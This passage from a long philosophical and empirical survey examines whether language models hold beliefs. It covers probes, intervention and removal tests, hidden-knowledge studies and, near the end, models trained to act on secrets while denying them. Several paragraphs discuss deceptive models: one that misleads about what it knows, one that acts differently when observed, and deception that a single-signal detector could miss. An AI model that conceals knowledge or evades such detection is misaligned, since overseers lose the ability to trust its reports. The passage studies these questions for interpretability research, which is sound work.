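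When the masked network is observed, it outputs "don't know" whatever the experimenter does to h. But changing h from +1 to −1 lowers the score for "yes" from 2 to −2, so the network passes the intervention test if the experimenter can read the scores or send the observer away. It fails the output test if it is always observed and only its actual outputs count.

| Test | Idle | Concealed | Masked, always watched |
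|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding: does the belief shorten a description of the activations? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intervention: does it predict the effects of changing h? | No | Yes, on the path | Yes, on the answer scores |
| Output: does it predict what the network ordinarily does? | No | Yes, on the path | No |

The encoding test is too easy to pass. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate the problem with Othello-GPT, a network that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello without giving it the rules or a description of the board. Probes could read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7%, or about one square per board. But a powerful enough probe could have learned the rules during its own training, recovered the list of moves from the activations, and computed the position from those moves. It would then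 have succeeded even if the network did not represent the board.

Dennett's measure offers a partial defence, because a description has to include the rule for reading the pattern. A probe that contains the rules of Othello is much longer than a linear probe, so counting the probe's length would favour information that is already explicit in the activations. It would not exclude the idle network, though, because the rule for reading h could hardly be shorter.

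The output test makes behaviour the criterion for belief again. If a pattern counts only because it predicts outputs, an observer with enough outputs could have ascribed the belief without opening the network. The test also counts patterns that have no effect on outputs. If we added a second unit g to the concealed network, always equal to h, and g determined the path instead, the activation of h would still predict every choice, but reversing h alone would not change any of them. This is not a problem for an interpretationist, because the network as a whole still acts on the state of the ice. It matters to anyone who has trained a probe on h and wants to know what the probe detects.

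A belief can also have no effect on the next output but a large effect on a later one. Suppose a machine has two hidden states, A and B. In either state it first prints 0 or 1 with equal probability, then prints 1 if it started in A and 0 if it started in B. An observer who is sure the machine started in A and another who is sure it started in B will make the same forecast for the first digit but opposite forecasts for the second. Researchers call an ideal observer's probabilities for the hidden states a belief state. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) describes an experiment in which off-the-shelf language models read long sequences from processes of this general kind. Linear probes, fitted at 1,000 positions in a sequence and tested at 4,000 others, recovered the belief states from the models' activations. The researchers compared the probes with several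 controls, including one for the hypothesis that a model tracks only its predictions for the next symbol.

That experiment concerns what the activations encode, and *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) shows why this does not settle what a model uses. In OLMo-2-1B, a small language model, a linear probe accurately read an ideal observer's beliefs. The researchers then tried patching, which replaces activations with those from another run. It failed completely, even when they replaced all the activations at the chosen location. This is about as close as a real model has come to the idle version of the toy network. However, the result applies only to that location. Later layers of a language model can fetch information from earlier words, so the model may have relied on another copy of it.

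Interventions that are too large can mislead in the other direction. Suppose that c, the weight from h to the path, is only 0.01. Going round then never scores more than 0.01, while crossing scores 0.5, so h never affects a choice. An experimenter who sets h to 100 raises the score for going round to 1 and sends the network round the ice, which gives h a use it does not normally have. The intervention test is still the best of the three, provided that researchers keep their changes within the range the network produces by itself and check for other copies.

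### Where the interpreter starts

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, connects this choice of data with an older dispute. In 1973 Donald Davidson described radical interpretation, the task of working out someone's beliefs, desires and meanings from scratch. Davidson allowed the interpreter only facts about behaviour, and Dennett's intentional stance belongs to the same tradition. David Lewis replied in 1974 with an imaginary man called Karl, about whom the interpreter knows every physical fact. Chalmers thinks AI research has introduced another starting point. The interpreter of a neural network starts with computational facts, including the network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and may also need facts about its surroundings.

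In Karl's case this was a thought experiment, because nobody could collect the data, whereas engineers have nearly all the computational facts about a language model. But an interpreter with more facts still needs a way to decide which ones matter. For example, h tracks the ice in both the idle network and the concealed one, so this fact doesn't distinguish them.

Chalmers finds two principles in most theories of mental content for selecting the facts that determine what a state represents. Under the information principle, which concerns a state's causes, the state represents something if it correlates with that thing under suitable conditions. Under the use principle, it represents something if it drives processing and behaviour directed at that thing. Researchers look for information by probing and for use by intervening on the state.

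Each principle helps fill gaps in the other. The information principle works well for perception, where a cell in the visual system may fire when an edge is present, but less well for abstract matters such as addition or democracy. The use principle handles these better but often doesn't settle exactly what a state represents. Any combination of the two must also allow for mistakes. If fog makes h stick at +1, the concealed network will go round thick ice, and it seems right to say that it falsely believes the ice is thin. Although h then carries no information about the ice, it still represents thin ice because h tracked the ice under the conditions in which the network learned to rely on it.

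Othello-GPT meets both conditions. A probe classified some of its activations as a black tile on square e4. When researchers altered those activations to match a white tile, the network chose moves that suited a white tile. Chalmers takes this as stronger evidence for a belief-like state than the probe result alone. An experiment on the language model GPT-J had a more mixed result. Researchers changed the model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly there. Yet when they gave it "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed that the tower was in Rome could name it when asked about towers in Rome as easily as they could say where it was. The altered state resembles Stich's rules of grammar, which have some effects but combine with little else.

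People believe that Paris is the capital of France even when they are asleep, and Chalmers calls such beliefs dispositional. In a network, these beliefs would lie in the weights, while the activations would hold only the judgements active at the time. A probe that reads "true" while the model processes a sentence about Paris has therefore detected only a passing judgement. For the model to hold the belief, its weights would have to produce that judgement reliably whenever the subject came up.

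Chalmers also separates the content of a state from the attitude towards it. A network that represents an earthquake may be registering that one has happened, supposing that one has, or aiming to cause one. Probes that sort true sentences from false ones do not detect goals, and he sees no obvious way to extend them to do so. This is a serious gap in the search for concealed knowledge, because showing that a system is concealing something requires evidence of what it is trying to do as well as what it knows.

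Some people doubt that a machine without a mind can believe anything. Chalmers avoids this dispute by speaking of generalised attitudes, which even a thermostat can have because it represents the room's temperature and has a target for it. This less demanding notion will often be enough for investigating whether a model's actions depend on a fact that its answers contradict.

### Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards

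Information and use apply to representations of every kind, including those of grammar or colour. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what more a representation needs if it is to do the work of belief. They are the two philosophers who had found that early probes failed on negated sentences. They propose four standards, which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

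- Accuracy: what a probe decodes should mostly be true on subjects where the model ought to know the answers.
- Coherence: the decoded beliefs should fit together, and should not change when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning.
- Uniformity: the same way of decoding should work across different subjects.
- Use: the model should rely on the representation, in the way that believers rely on beliefs, when it works out what to write.

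Herrmann and Levinstein ask for accuracy because true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. Davidson's interpreter makes a similar assumption about a stranger, who presumably has true beliefs about obvious matters such as whether it is raining, though not necessarily about harder ones such as monetary policy. They considered requiring only that the beliefs be reasonable given the model's training, but rejected this because it is hard to say which false beliefs would be reasonable for a system trained on most of the good text on the internet. However, researchers can measure accuracy only on settled questions, where the true answer is also the widely accepted one.

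Coherence can be tested even on questions whose answers are unknown. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model's probabilities for "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1. The standard also covers combinations of sentences. If a probe gives 0.9 to "Paris is in France" and 0.8 to "Proust was a French author", the probability it gives to both being true should be between 0.7 and 0.8. The lower limit is 0.7 because the chances of each being false add up to only 0.3. This standard is much stricter than the one used in the early unlabelled method, but a probe that tracked the mistaken opinions of a consistent observer would still meet it.

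Uniformity differs from the other requirements. Herrmann and Levinstein describe it as a pragmatic requirement that makes a representation useful to the people measuring it, and they expect its demands to change as methods improve. If a model stored truths about cities along one direction and truths about plants along another, and used both, it would be strange to say that it had no beliefs about plants. A lack of uniformity is a good reason to distrust a probe on a new subject, but a weak reason to deny that the model believes anything.

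In their example of use, a model advises someone who is about to go out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then push its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If it now recommends the newspaper, which gives some protection, that is evidence that it was using the belief. The new advice is worse, but it makes sense for someone who wants to stay dry and no longer believes that umbrellas help.

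Dishonest models complicate this standard. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that honest and deceptive systems both do better with more true beliefs but behave quite differently. Suppose a model knows p but says that p is false in order to mislead. If researchers reverse its representation of p, the model may start to say that p is true, giving a more accurate answer because its belief is now less accurate. A researcher who expected the intervention to make the answers worse would wrongly conclude that the model had not been using the representation. To interpret the result correctly, the researcher has to consider what the model might be trying to achieve, and so must ascribe a belief and a desire together, as Dennett did.

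By these standards, even the concealed toy network has a belief only to a small degree. It does well on accuracy and use, but it represents only one fact, so there is almost nothing on which to assess its coherence and uniformity. That seems right, because although ascribing a belief to the network helped predict its path, a belief differs from a switch mostly in being held alongside other beliefs.

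Herrmann and Levinstein preferred to look inside language models partly because the models' behaviour offered so little evidence. The models could output text, but they did not make long-term plans, and they had no use for money, so nobody could discover their opinions by offering them bets. This reason is now weaker. Goldstein and Levinstein point to coding agents that break a task into parts, write and test programs, and revise their plans when something fails, which gives an interpretationist much more evidence. The better reason to look inside today is that a capable agent might choose its behaviour with an observer in mind.

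Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against all four standards. They trained linear probes on activations from the residual stream (the running total that each layer takes as input and adds to) and from single attention heads (which carry information from one word to another). Large models did well on accuracy, and steering them along the probes' directions reliably changed their behaviour. Coherence was moderate. When the training data covered diverse subjects, the probes found directions that worked consistently across them. The results for single heads were particularly encouraging, and the two conclude that language models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts.

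This is the most direct evidence so far that one kind of internal state can meet several of the standards together. It goes well beyond the work on early probes, which had not shown that the models used what the probes read. Moderate coherence is a shortfall, although people are not perfectly coherent either. The result on uniformity depends on the training data, as it did for Ying and colleagues, who found a general truth direction but did not help the model by steering along it. So it matters whether a single direction meets all four standards, or whether one direction is uniform and the model uses another. The steering results are also weaker evidence of use if the steering pushed the models' internal states outside their ordinary range.

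### Patterns that no single state stands for

All four standards apply to a representation that someone has already found. A system may also have a tacit pattern, a regularity in its behaviour that no single internal state stands for. In Dennett's example, the designer of a chess program complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. The rival program had explicit representations, but nothing in it meant "I should get my queen out early".

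A simple mechanism could produce this. On an empty board, a queen in the centre can move to 27 squares, a rook to 14, a bishop to 13 and a knight to 8. A program that favours positions where its pieces can reach many squares will therefore tend to develop its queen too soon, even though its code deals with squares and moves and has no rule about when to bring out a queen.

Under the output test, the program's "belief" is real because it predicts the moves. The program has no internal state that means "queen out early", so someone who required such a state would miss a pattern that any good opponent could exploit. Even a state that researchers do find may mean little in isolation. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* describes a hypothetical network with a unit that works like a loop counter in a computer program, which makes sense only to someone who understands the program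 around it.

Defenders of the internal approach can accept the example but limit what it shows. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model that tracked truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation. Chalmers likewise thinks that a system can have beliefs and desires without an architecture built around them. Researchers can also still intervene on the chess program by changing how much weight it gives to reachable squares and checking whether the queen stays on its starting square.

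It is also much harder for a network to respond to a changing fact without representing it than to have a standing habit that it doesn't represent. If a network goes round thin ice and crosses thick ice, the difference in the ice must change its activations, because everything that affects its outputs passes through them. That change may be spread over thousands of units in a form that no simple probe can read. The argument doesn't apply to a habit that is the same in every game, like bringing the queen out early, or to a fact that never changes, such as salt not being green, because the activations don't need to vary with either.

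A model that deceives strategically tries to give someone a false belief in order to bring about an outcome. To do this it needs information about the facts, what its listener thinks and how the listener will react. This information varies from case to case, so it must leave traces in the activations. But nothing inside the model has to represent "I am deceiving this person". The deceit might consist in how simpler states combine. Different wordings of the same question might trigger different mechanisms. Or the model might search through possible replies and settle on misleading ones because they score well. In any of these cases, a detector built to find a single signal for deception could miss it. Researchers would do better to look for the information that deception requires, such as a representation of what the listener will conclude, and then test whether the model's replies change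 when the listener's situation does.

### Belief or acceptance

Friedman and Duede raise a different objection. They argue that even a clear internal state could meet all four standards and still be only an acceptance, a notion they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. A guide leading schoolchildren across a lake may treat the ice as thin although she thinks it is probably thick. What she accepts guides her actions, coheres with her other plans, can concern any subject and may be true.

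The guide would cross the same ice alone, and her opinion of its thickness would not change when she went back for the children. To tell which state someone is in, an investigator has to vary the stakes and the evidence separately, because a belief should change with the evidence but not with the stakes.

Friedman and Duede think that probes are too coarse for this and would have researchers start with behaviour. They draw a parallel with neuroscience. Nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation. Some weakly electric fish adjust their electric fields when they meet, to avoid jamming each other's sense of location. Scientists studied this response with signals that covered the whole fish. They realised that prey produce much narrower signals only after watching the fish hunt, and using those signals revealed a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have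 missed. With a language model, researchers would vary such things as its instructions, the wording of prompts, the tools it can use and how much of a conversation it is given.

Friedman and Duede discuss an experiment in which Geng and colleagues asked models whether governments should ban single-use plastics and had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models had read or debated further material, both their stated opinions and their choices shifted. Friedman and Duede remark that one can report this result without mentioning belief. That may be an advantage for predicting what a model will do, but it means the experiment doesn't settle whether the models changed their beliefs or only what they accepted in that conversation, a distinction that probes supposedly miss too.

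The internal approach's best reply is that researchers can read the activations while varying the context. A further change to the concealed network shows what they would gain. Suppose the network sometimes carries passengers and avoids all ice when it does. There are two ways it could do this. In one design, passengers do not change h but add 3 to the score for going round, so on thick ice that score is −2 + 3 = 1, which is higher than the 0.5 for crossing. In the other, passengers set h to +1, and going round scores 2.

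| Ice | Passengers | h if caution is added later | h if passengers change it | Path in both designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin | No | +1 | +1 | Goes round |
| Thin | Yes | +1 | +1 | Goes round |
| Thick | No | −1 | −1 | Crosses |
| Thick | Yes | −1 | +1 | Goes round |

The two designs always choose the same path and never answer questions about the ice, so no record of their behaviour can distinguish them. Their activations differ in the last row. In the design that adds caution later, h behaves like a belief because it varies with the ice but not with the stakes. In the design where passengers change h, it behaves like an acceptance. A probe trained on trips without passengers and then applied to trips with them would reveal the difference.

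In a richer system, behaviour might reveal it too. The guide would probably say that the ice was thick if one of the children asked. But a model that withholds what it knows might not reveal it when asked. Friedman and Duede also accept that models may behave differently when they detect that they are being observed. Reading activations is most valuable in those cases.

The reply concedes Friedman and Duede's point that a probe tested in one setting cannot support the claim. Someone who had probed h only on trips without passengers would have called it a belief in both designs. Friedman and Duede describe designing suitable data for a probe as "a research task in itself", and for a large model it would be. Researchers would need prompts that raise the stakes without adding evidence, and others that add evidence without raising the stakes. For example, they could tell a model that a patient's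 life depends on whether two drugs interact, and separately give it a new laboratory result. If the probe's reading changed with the laboratory result but not with the stakes, and if changing the activations within their normal range altered the model's advice, the state would have passed a test that an acceptance should fail.

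## Facts a model encodes but never states

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) looks for unexpressed information in language models using simple factual questions, such as who wrote a particular book. It compares how well a model's outputs separate right answers from wrong ones with how well a probe on the model's activations does. The probe did better on all three models tested, and it sometimes picked out a right answer that the model had failed to produce in a thousand attempts. Gekhman and colleagues call the difference hidden knowledge, but the models had no evident reason to hide anything, since the prompts asked for the correct answer.

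### Counting correctly ranked pairs

The usual test of whether a model knows a fact is to ask about it once and mark the reply. The reply may depend on luck or wording, however, and it reveals little about how the model rates other answers. Gekhman and colleagues instead collect many plausible answers to a question and pair each correct one with each incorrect one. They then choose a scoring method, which uses information from the model to give every answer a number. The model's knowledge of the fact, relative to that method, is

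K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs

A tie counts as a failure. By this measure, the model knows the fact perfectly if K is 1. The full definition averages K over every way of phrasing the question, but the study used only one phrasing per question.

Suppose the question is who wrote *Middlemarch*. "George Eliot" and "Mary Ann Evans" are both correct, because George Eliot was Evans's pen name. Pairing each with each of five wrong answers gives 10 pairs. The table gives invented scores from three methods: the probability that the model writes the answer, the probability that it calls the answer correct when shown it, and the output of a probe.

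| Answer | Correct? | Writes it | Calls it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| George Eliot | Yes | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Mary Ann Evans | Yes | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Jane Austen | No | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Thomas Hardy | No | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Charles Dickens | No | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Charlotte Brontë | No | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Elizabeth Gaskell | No | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

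K is 0.9 by the probe and 0.7 by the better of the two output measures, so the relative gap is (0.9 − 0.7) ÷ 0.7, or about 29%. Even the probe does not show perfect knowledge, because it ranks Gaskell above Evans.

A scoring method is external if it uses only the probabilities the model assigns to text, and internal if it can also use the model's activations. On this definition, a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal method gives a higher average K than every external one, by a margin too large to attribute to chance.

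### A thousand answers to each question

Gekhman and colleagues tested three open models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, on about 1,700 questions each. The questions were about who someone married, who wrote a book, which company made a product and which label a musician recorded for. Each had one clear answer that was hard to guess. For each question, the model gave its top answer and then 1,000 more, sampled from its own probabilities. The answer on record was missing for 64% of questions, so the researchers added it in those cases. A separate language model marked all the answers.

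The internal method was a linear probe that read the model's activations after it had processed a question and a candidate answer. The researchers trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly, and for each one they sampled more answers until they also had a wrong one. They left out questions that the model got wrong because the probe might have learned to detect whether the model knew an answer at all, instead of which answer was right. The external methods used the model's probability of writing the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and its probability of calling the answer correct.

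The probe gave a higher average K than any external method for every model and every type of question. The relative gap averaged 40%, but was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. Asking a model to judge an answer always worked better than measuring how likely the model was to write it, and for Llama it worked nearly as well as the probe. Llama could therefore recognise many correct answers that it was unlikely to produce.

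For 56% of questions, every answer the model produced was wrong. Most surprisingly, for some of these, amounting to 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the answer on record above every wrong candidate. The figure falls to 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1%. A random ranking would seldom put the right answer first, because the models produced many different answers per question, averaging more than 200 for questions about spouses.

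"Never" here means not once in 1,000 attempts with one prompt. An answer with a 0.3% chance of appearing on each attempt has about a 5% chance of being missed every time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The models probably gave most of these answers a probability below 0.3% but above zero.

The researchers asked Gemma which company makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, "Volvo" 1.2% and "Volvo Buses" almost nothing. Ranking the answers by how likely Gemma was to write them put 3 of 8 pairs in the right order, and ranking them by how likely it was to call them correct put 5 in order. The probe got all 8 right. This question is not among the 9%, because Gemma did sometimes write "Volvo", but it shows how a strong association can make a model unlikely to state a fact it encodes.

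### What the probe learned from labels

The probe learned from 4,000 labelled answers, while the external methods used the model's unadjusted probabilities. The researchers removed overlapping questions from the probe's training data, so the labels did not teach it the test facts. But the labels may have taught it to detect signals that the outputs also contain.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a simple example. Let z be the right answer to a question, either 0 or 1, and suppose the model's internal state holds z. The model gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of z − 2, which is always negative. It therefore answers 0 every time and is wrong whenever z is 1. A probe on the internal state is always right, even when the model is wrong. But a classifier that uses only the score for answer 1 is always right too, since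 a score of −1 means z is 1 and a score of −2 means z is 0.

They also ran a matched comparison on a model with 1.4 billion weights. The model read a list pairing items with tasks and then had to recall the task for one item. They trained one classifier on the model's final activations and another on its scores for the 25 possible answers. On 193 questions that the fully trained model got wrong, the activation classifier got 14.0% right and the score classifier 18.1%. A more sensitive measure showed no reliable difference between the two classifiers. The experiment does not refute Gekhman and colleagues, because it was small and the facts were in the prompt instead of the weights.

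The definition of hidden knowledge requires a probe to beat every external method, but the study tried only three. A language model computes scores for tens of thousands of pieces of text from a few thousand final activations, so the full set of scores usually determines those activations almost completely. A classifier trained on the same labels as the probe, with access to all the scores, might therefore match any probe on the last layer. The 40% gap shows that a trained reading of activations beats simple readings of outputs, which is less than the definition requires.

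A probe trained on labels may also pick up plausibility cues common to all broadly trained models, instead of what this particular model has stored. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem by predicting whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or those of another model reading the same question. Over the full test sets, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage, apparently because the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions. On questions that only one model got right, the model's own activations did better by about 5% for facts, but no better for mathematics.

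So activations do contain some information about what a particular model has stored, though much of a probe's success may come from other sources. Ranking answers to the same question avoids part of this problem, because detecting that the question is hard doesn't help a probe rank them. Part of the problem may remain, however. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that a model recalls a false association, such as B58 with BMW, through much the same internal steps as a fact, and concluded that activations mainly reflect recall rather than truth.

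### Control tasks and removal tests

Before researchers applied probes to truth, they worried about what the probes learn for themselves. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this. Probes on ELMo, an early language model, identified each word's part of speech with about 97% accuracy. Hewitt and Liang then randomly assigned one of the 45 part-of-speech labels to every word in the vocabulary, and trained new probes to predict these labels. A probe can succeed at this control task only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The paper defines selectivity as accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus accuracy on the control task.

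A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a difference of only 4.5 points. The second probe's high accuracy on the real labels is therefore weak evidence that ELMo encodes grammar.

The probe in the hidden knowledge study was linear and was tested on new facts, so memorised labels would not have helped it much. Its correct training examples were answers the model was likely to give, so it might have learned to score likely answers highly, but that would not explain its success with the 9%, where the right answers were very unlikely. In those cases the right answer is the only candidate that the model did not write, and the probe might score it highly for some irrelevant reason, such as its neat form. A more useful comparison would be to add the answer to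 some other question in the same way and count how often the probe ranks it first.

Such controls cannot show that the model uses the information. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested for use by removing information from BERT, another early language model. They trained a linear probe to read a grammatical property from BERT's activations, then deleted the direction in activation space that the probe relied on. They repeated this until no new linear probe could read the property, and then measured how the model's word predictions changed. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

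| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy before | After deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical role in the sentence | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The probe could detect where phrases start, but deleting this information did no harm. Deleting part-of-speech information did far more damage than deleting random directions, the control. The result for grammatical roles is harder to interpret, because deleting 738 random directions did nearly as much damage as deleting the role information.

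These figures come from a setting where BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, deleting information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than the random control did. Information that seems unused in one task may thus have a small effect in another. Deleting information at one layer also shows only whether later layers depend on it being there, since the model may already have used it.

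### Tests of use since 2025

Later experiments confirm that information can be readable without affecting a model's output, and vice versa. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the activations for the parts of the image that showed the objects, but replacing those activations did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the activations for the same parts changed the answer, even though probes could recover little about the count from them.

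Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a single truth probe. They instructed Gemma-2-9B, which also appears in the hidden knowledge study, to judge factual statements wrongly. They used a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to represent the model's activations as combinations of 16,384 features, of which only a few are active at once. They ranked the features by how strongly the probe relied on them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists.

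Removing 16 features that ranked highly for both the probe and the model's answers changed the answer to 13% of statements, and removing 54 such features changed 27%. Removing 16 that mattered mainly to the probe changed 6%, and removing 16 random ones changed 1%. A probe for truth can therefore mix information that the model relies on heavily with information that it barely uses. However, these figures concern a model's judgments of statements it is shown, not facts that it fails to recall.

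Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested directly for such facts. They asked eight models, with one to eight billion weights, 500 factual questions each and studied the first piece of each answer. They called a failure readable if some middle layer favoured the right answer over answers to other questions of the same type. With a trained probe, 27 to 31% of failures were readable, compared with 10 to 15% with a control probe trained on random labels.

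Deleting the direction for the right answer at the layer where it was easiest to read lowered that answer's final score, relative to its strongest rival, by between 1.4 and 3.5. Deleting a random direction of the same size changed the relative score by less than 0.1. Because a model's probabilities depend on the exponentials of its scores, the deletion made the right answer roughly 4 to 33 times less likely relative to the rival. The information was evidently raising the right answer's score, but not enough to exceed the rival's.

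This test gives better evidence than a probe alone that a model uses what it encodes, although Ruscio and Thompson note that the selection of cases still needs checking record by record. They also found that the model was not close to stating the readable answers. When they raised support for the right answer to the level typical of successes, the model corrected readable failures less often than unreadable ones with a similar gap in scores. They decline to call a readable answer a belief.

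### Idle or hard to retrieve

Gekhman and colleagues also used their probe to choose among the answers a model had produced. Average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%, a relative improvement of 12%. Choosing the most probable answer would have given 22.3%, so using the activations added 1.4 percentage points over this simple use of the outputs. When the researchers added the right answer wherever it was missing, accuracy with the probe reached 32.0%.

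The improvement is real, but it doesn't show that the models could retrieve the facts without the probe. A probe that selects answers adds a new route from the activations to the output, like the wire that connects a sealed thermometer to the heating. The 12% also comes from different facts than the 9% case, because the probe can only choose an answer the model has produced at least once.

Keeping the weights fixed and changing the circumstances is a better way to test whether a model doesn't use a fact it encodes or merely has trouble retrieving it. Ruscio and Thompson found questions that a model answered correctly with one prompt format and wrongly with another. When they copied late-layer activations from the successful run into the failing one, the model chose the correct first token of the answer in 56 to 89% of cases. When they copied activations from a different question, it did so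 in at most 12%.

More time to compute can also help a model state facts it encodes. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that can answer either immediately or after writing out their reasoning. Some of the questions were of the same four types as in the earlier study. The researchers counted how many questions each model answered correctly at least once in up to 100 attempts. Reasoning raised this number for every model, and in some cases nearly doubled it.

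Few of the questions needed any logical steps, so the researchers looked for other explanations of why reasoning helped. They replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Its accuracy on a set of difficult questions still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%, which suggests that it used the extra computation. Real reasoning helped more, largely because it brought up related facts. When the researchers gave the model a short list of those facts and turned reasoning off, they recovered most of the gain.

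Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, reached a similar conclusion without reading any activations. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply the answer after reading the passage that led up to it, and as known if the model could also answer four separate questions, two of which asked for the fact in reverse. For example, a model may correctly name the club where Oasis played their first show, but fail to name the band that played its first show at the Boardwalk club.

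GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall about 26 to 34%. Facts from rarely visited pages were the hardest to recall. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of them and could directly recall 63.3% of those it encoded. With reasoning, models recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they encoded but did not directly know, and 5 to 20% of those they did not encode. Calderon and colleagues suggest that models may be able to express much of their apparently hidden knowledge in some contexts but not others.

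Their explanation probably covers many of the 9%, since those failures occurred with one prompt and no reasoning. It is less certain to cover all of them, because the later studies used other models. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that further training can also improve recall, but this is weaker evidence about the original model because training changes the weights.

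### Verdicts on the unspoken answers

Suppose the probe ranks a singer's correct record label above every wrong one, but the model has not named that label in 1,000 attempts. The accounts of belief differ on whether the model believes that this is the singer's label.

| Account | Does the model believe it? | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking measure of Gekhman and colleagues | It knows the answer perfectly | A wrong answer that the probe ranks higher |
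| Representationalism | Undecided, because nothing shows that the fact is available for reasoning | A conclusion that depends on the fact |
| Ryle's dispositions | Probably not, because the model does not say it when asked | Signs of the belief in other behaviour |
| Schwitzgebel's belief* | No, because it does not consistently give the answer | Consistent right answers |
| Elga and Rayo's access table | The row for this question is empty | Enough entries in other rows |
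| Interpretationism | No, because the belief predicts the wrong behaviour | Better predictions in other situations |
| Herrmann and Levinstein's standards | Only in part, because the ranking is accurate but does not test coherence or use | Success on those two standards |

An interpretationist would conclude that the model does not know the answer, because assuming ignorance lets an observer record its behaviour in fewer bits. If the observer assumes that the model knows the answer and wants to give it, and so expects it to be right 90% of the time, recording 1,000 errors takes 1,000 × log₂(1/0.1), or about 3,300 bits. If the observer assumes ignorance and expects a right answer 0.3% of the time, recording the same errors takes about 4 bits. Assuming that the model knows the answer but wants to hide it would remove the false predictions, but it would not predict anything that ignorance does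 not.

One objection to behaviour-based accounts is that the probe has found knowledge that behaviour missed. This assumes that readable information is knowledge, which hardly anyone accepts for the idle toy network. The objection would be more persuasive if the model recognised the answer when shown it, or produced the answer after some reasoning. People with a name on the tip of their tongue still know it, partly because they recognise it at once when someone else says it. But recognition is behaviour, so a dispositional account can count it, and the model would then be a case of partial belief.

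If the model never recognised the answer, and deleting the information changed nothing, no behaviour-based account should call the fact a belief. Some facts fall between idle information and belief. In the readable failures of Ruscio and Thompson, for example, the encoded fact raises the right answer's score, but not enough for the model to choose it. A belief should have more effect than that. If the fact affects nothing else, it is closer to a speaker's stored rules of grammar, which also have one narrow use.

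## Facts a model uses but withholds

A model that never names a singer's record label may be unable to retrieve it, but a model can also withhold a fact that it uses. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of language model to act on a secret but not reveal it when asked. Because they had chosen the secrets, they could check how well various methods uncovered them.

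### Three secrets and the traces they leave

The first kind of model plays a guessing game in which it gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. The word appeared nowhere in its training conversations, so the model had to infer it from the hints they contained. The second kind receives an instruction in each prompt, written in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. It obeys the instruction, for example by answering in the style of a telegram, but never reveals it. The third kind learned from 500 answers that all suited users of one gender, which was female for some copies and male for others.

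The researchers also trained each model on examples of refusals. The word-game model learned to respond that it had a secret word but to refuse to reveal it. The gender model learned to respond that it could not determine the user's gender, so it denies having knowledge that guides its other answers.

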